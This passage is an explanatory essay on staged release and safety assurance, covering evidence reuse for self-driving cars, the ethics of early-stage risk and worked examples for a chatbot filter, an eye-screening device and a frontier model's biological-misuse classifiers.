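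Even a good argument of this kind may not save much testing. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and is about to drive through the summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. Under worst-case assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. They keep the car's software the same throughout and leave software updates to future work.

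More old evidence can even increase the amount of new evidence required. In an example from Salako and colleagues, a self-driving car moves to a second city. Safe miles in the first city initially reduce the number it must drive in the second, but after enough of them that number rises again, without limit. A longer safe record is stronger evidence that the car is almost perfect in the first city, but the assessor has not ruled out that, if it is almost perfect there, it is worse in the second. This is unlikely, but a worst-case calculation includes the possibility until the assessor gives a reason to exclude it.

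The records also have to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A company that plans to expand a chatbot in stages should therefore record harmful requests that the filter missed separately from harmless requests that it blocked.

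Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria to decide whether its software is ready, because it considers no single measure sufficient. It treats each new location as a source of new uncertainty.

### Who bears the early risk

The main objection to staged release is that it gathers evidence by exposing people to a system nobody has yet shown to be safe. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Developers would then have to meet standards like those for medical research, such as avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy and sharing risks fairly.

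Pedestrians, unlike passengers, haven't agreed to the risk of a driverless taxi. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the risk to pedestrians. Total deaths would fall, but people who couldn't afford the taxis would be in more danger. He would therefore forbid any substantial increase in risk to an identifiable group, regardless of the average risk. In his 2022 talk *Test-centric safety assurance*, he argued that phased deployment doesn't make it safe to test cars without a driver.

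This is a good objection to using a stage's results to justify that stage, because the people in the first stage get no protection from what the company learns by exposing them. Each stage has to be acceptable on the evidence available before it starts. Bishop and colleagues' method can meet that condition because it calculates the risk of the next stage in advance, but the calculation is only as reliable as the assessor's initial confidence.

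Staged release fails for harm that nobody can reverse. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* points out that calling something an experiment suggests that it can be stopped or that people can withdraw. If a model gives one person the instructions for a dangerous virus, ending the trial doesn't retrieve those instructions. A smaller trial makes that first failure less likely but no less severe. The developer may not learn about the failure, because someone who plans an attack has good reason to hide it. Months without an incident could mean that the safeguards worked or that an attacker is still preparing.

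### Three illustrations

The right combination depends on how bad a failure is, whether anyone can undo it, how well testers can measure it and how often the system runs. The three deployments below are illustrations, and their figures aren't recommendations for real products.

| | Billing assistant's content filter | Eye-screening device | Frontier model with dangerous biological knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
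| Severity | An offensive reply | A patient may lose sight | Possibly a pandemic |
| Reversibility | An apology usually suffices | A later screening may catch the disease in time | None |
| Testability | Easy, with automated tests | Good but slow, with real patients | Good for parts of the safeguards, poor for the overall risk |
| Volume of use | Very high | Moderate | Very high, with deliberate attackers |
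| Main target | Reliability | Confidence | Confidence in the whole safety case |

Suppose the billing assistant writes 10,000 replies a month that its filter should block. At the limit of 1 in 1,000, about ten would get through. The company can reasonably release a filter that missed 2 in 5,000 in testing, which meets the reliability target. If a wrong release does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the company needs only 67% confidence under the stakes calculation, less than the earlier assessor's 87.5%. One month of use provides twice as much data as the test did, if someone counts the misses. The company should also have an alarm that goes off if the filter stops running. If the assistant could reveal other customers' bank details, the harm would be much worse, and a reliability target alone wouldn't be enough.

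A confidence target makes sense for the eye-screening device because a clinic may use the same version for years, and a patient whom it wrongly clears may not come back for months. Meeting that target can require a large trial. If a device truly catches 87.2% of cases, as the IDx-DR trial estimated, the manufacturer would need roughly 1,600 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of showing at 95% confidence that it catches at least 85%. The IDx-DR trial had about 200. A device that caught 90% would need only about 300, so the manufacturer might do better to improve the product than to run a huge trial. Staged release can help afterwards, particularly when clinics start using a different camera, but only if doctors re-examine some of the patients whom the device cleared, because otherwise nobody will find the missed cases in time.

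The frontier model also needs a limit on its classifiers' miss rate, but the developer's uncertainty about whether the classifiers meet that limit matters more than the limit itself. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that the classifiers miss at most 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests, but can't say how many they would miss otherwise. The expected miss rate could then be as high as about 0.0101, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the classifiers exceed the limit.

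The developer would therefore do better to work on that doubt than on the miss rate. It could check that the classifiers cover every route to the model, pay independent experts to attack them, and support backup claims with safeguards that don't depend on the same software. Barrett and colleagues observe that safety cases generally leave the decision-maker to ask how confident to be in a yes-or-no claim. That confidence should largely determine whether the developer releases this model, with a rule-out standard applying if the evidence falls short.

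The developer can still release the model in stages, perhaps to vetted biologists first. That would reduce the number of likely attackers, and honest users might report weaknesses. But a first month without incidents would not justify dropping the vetting.
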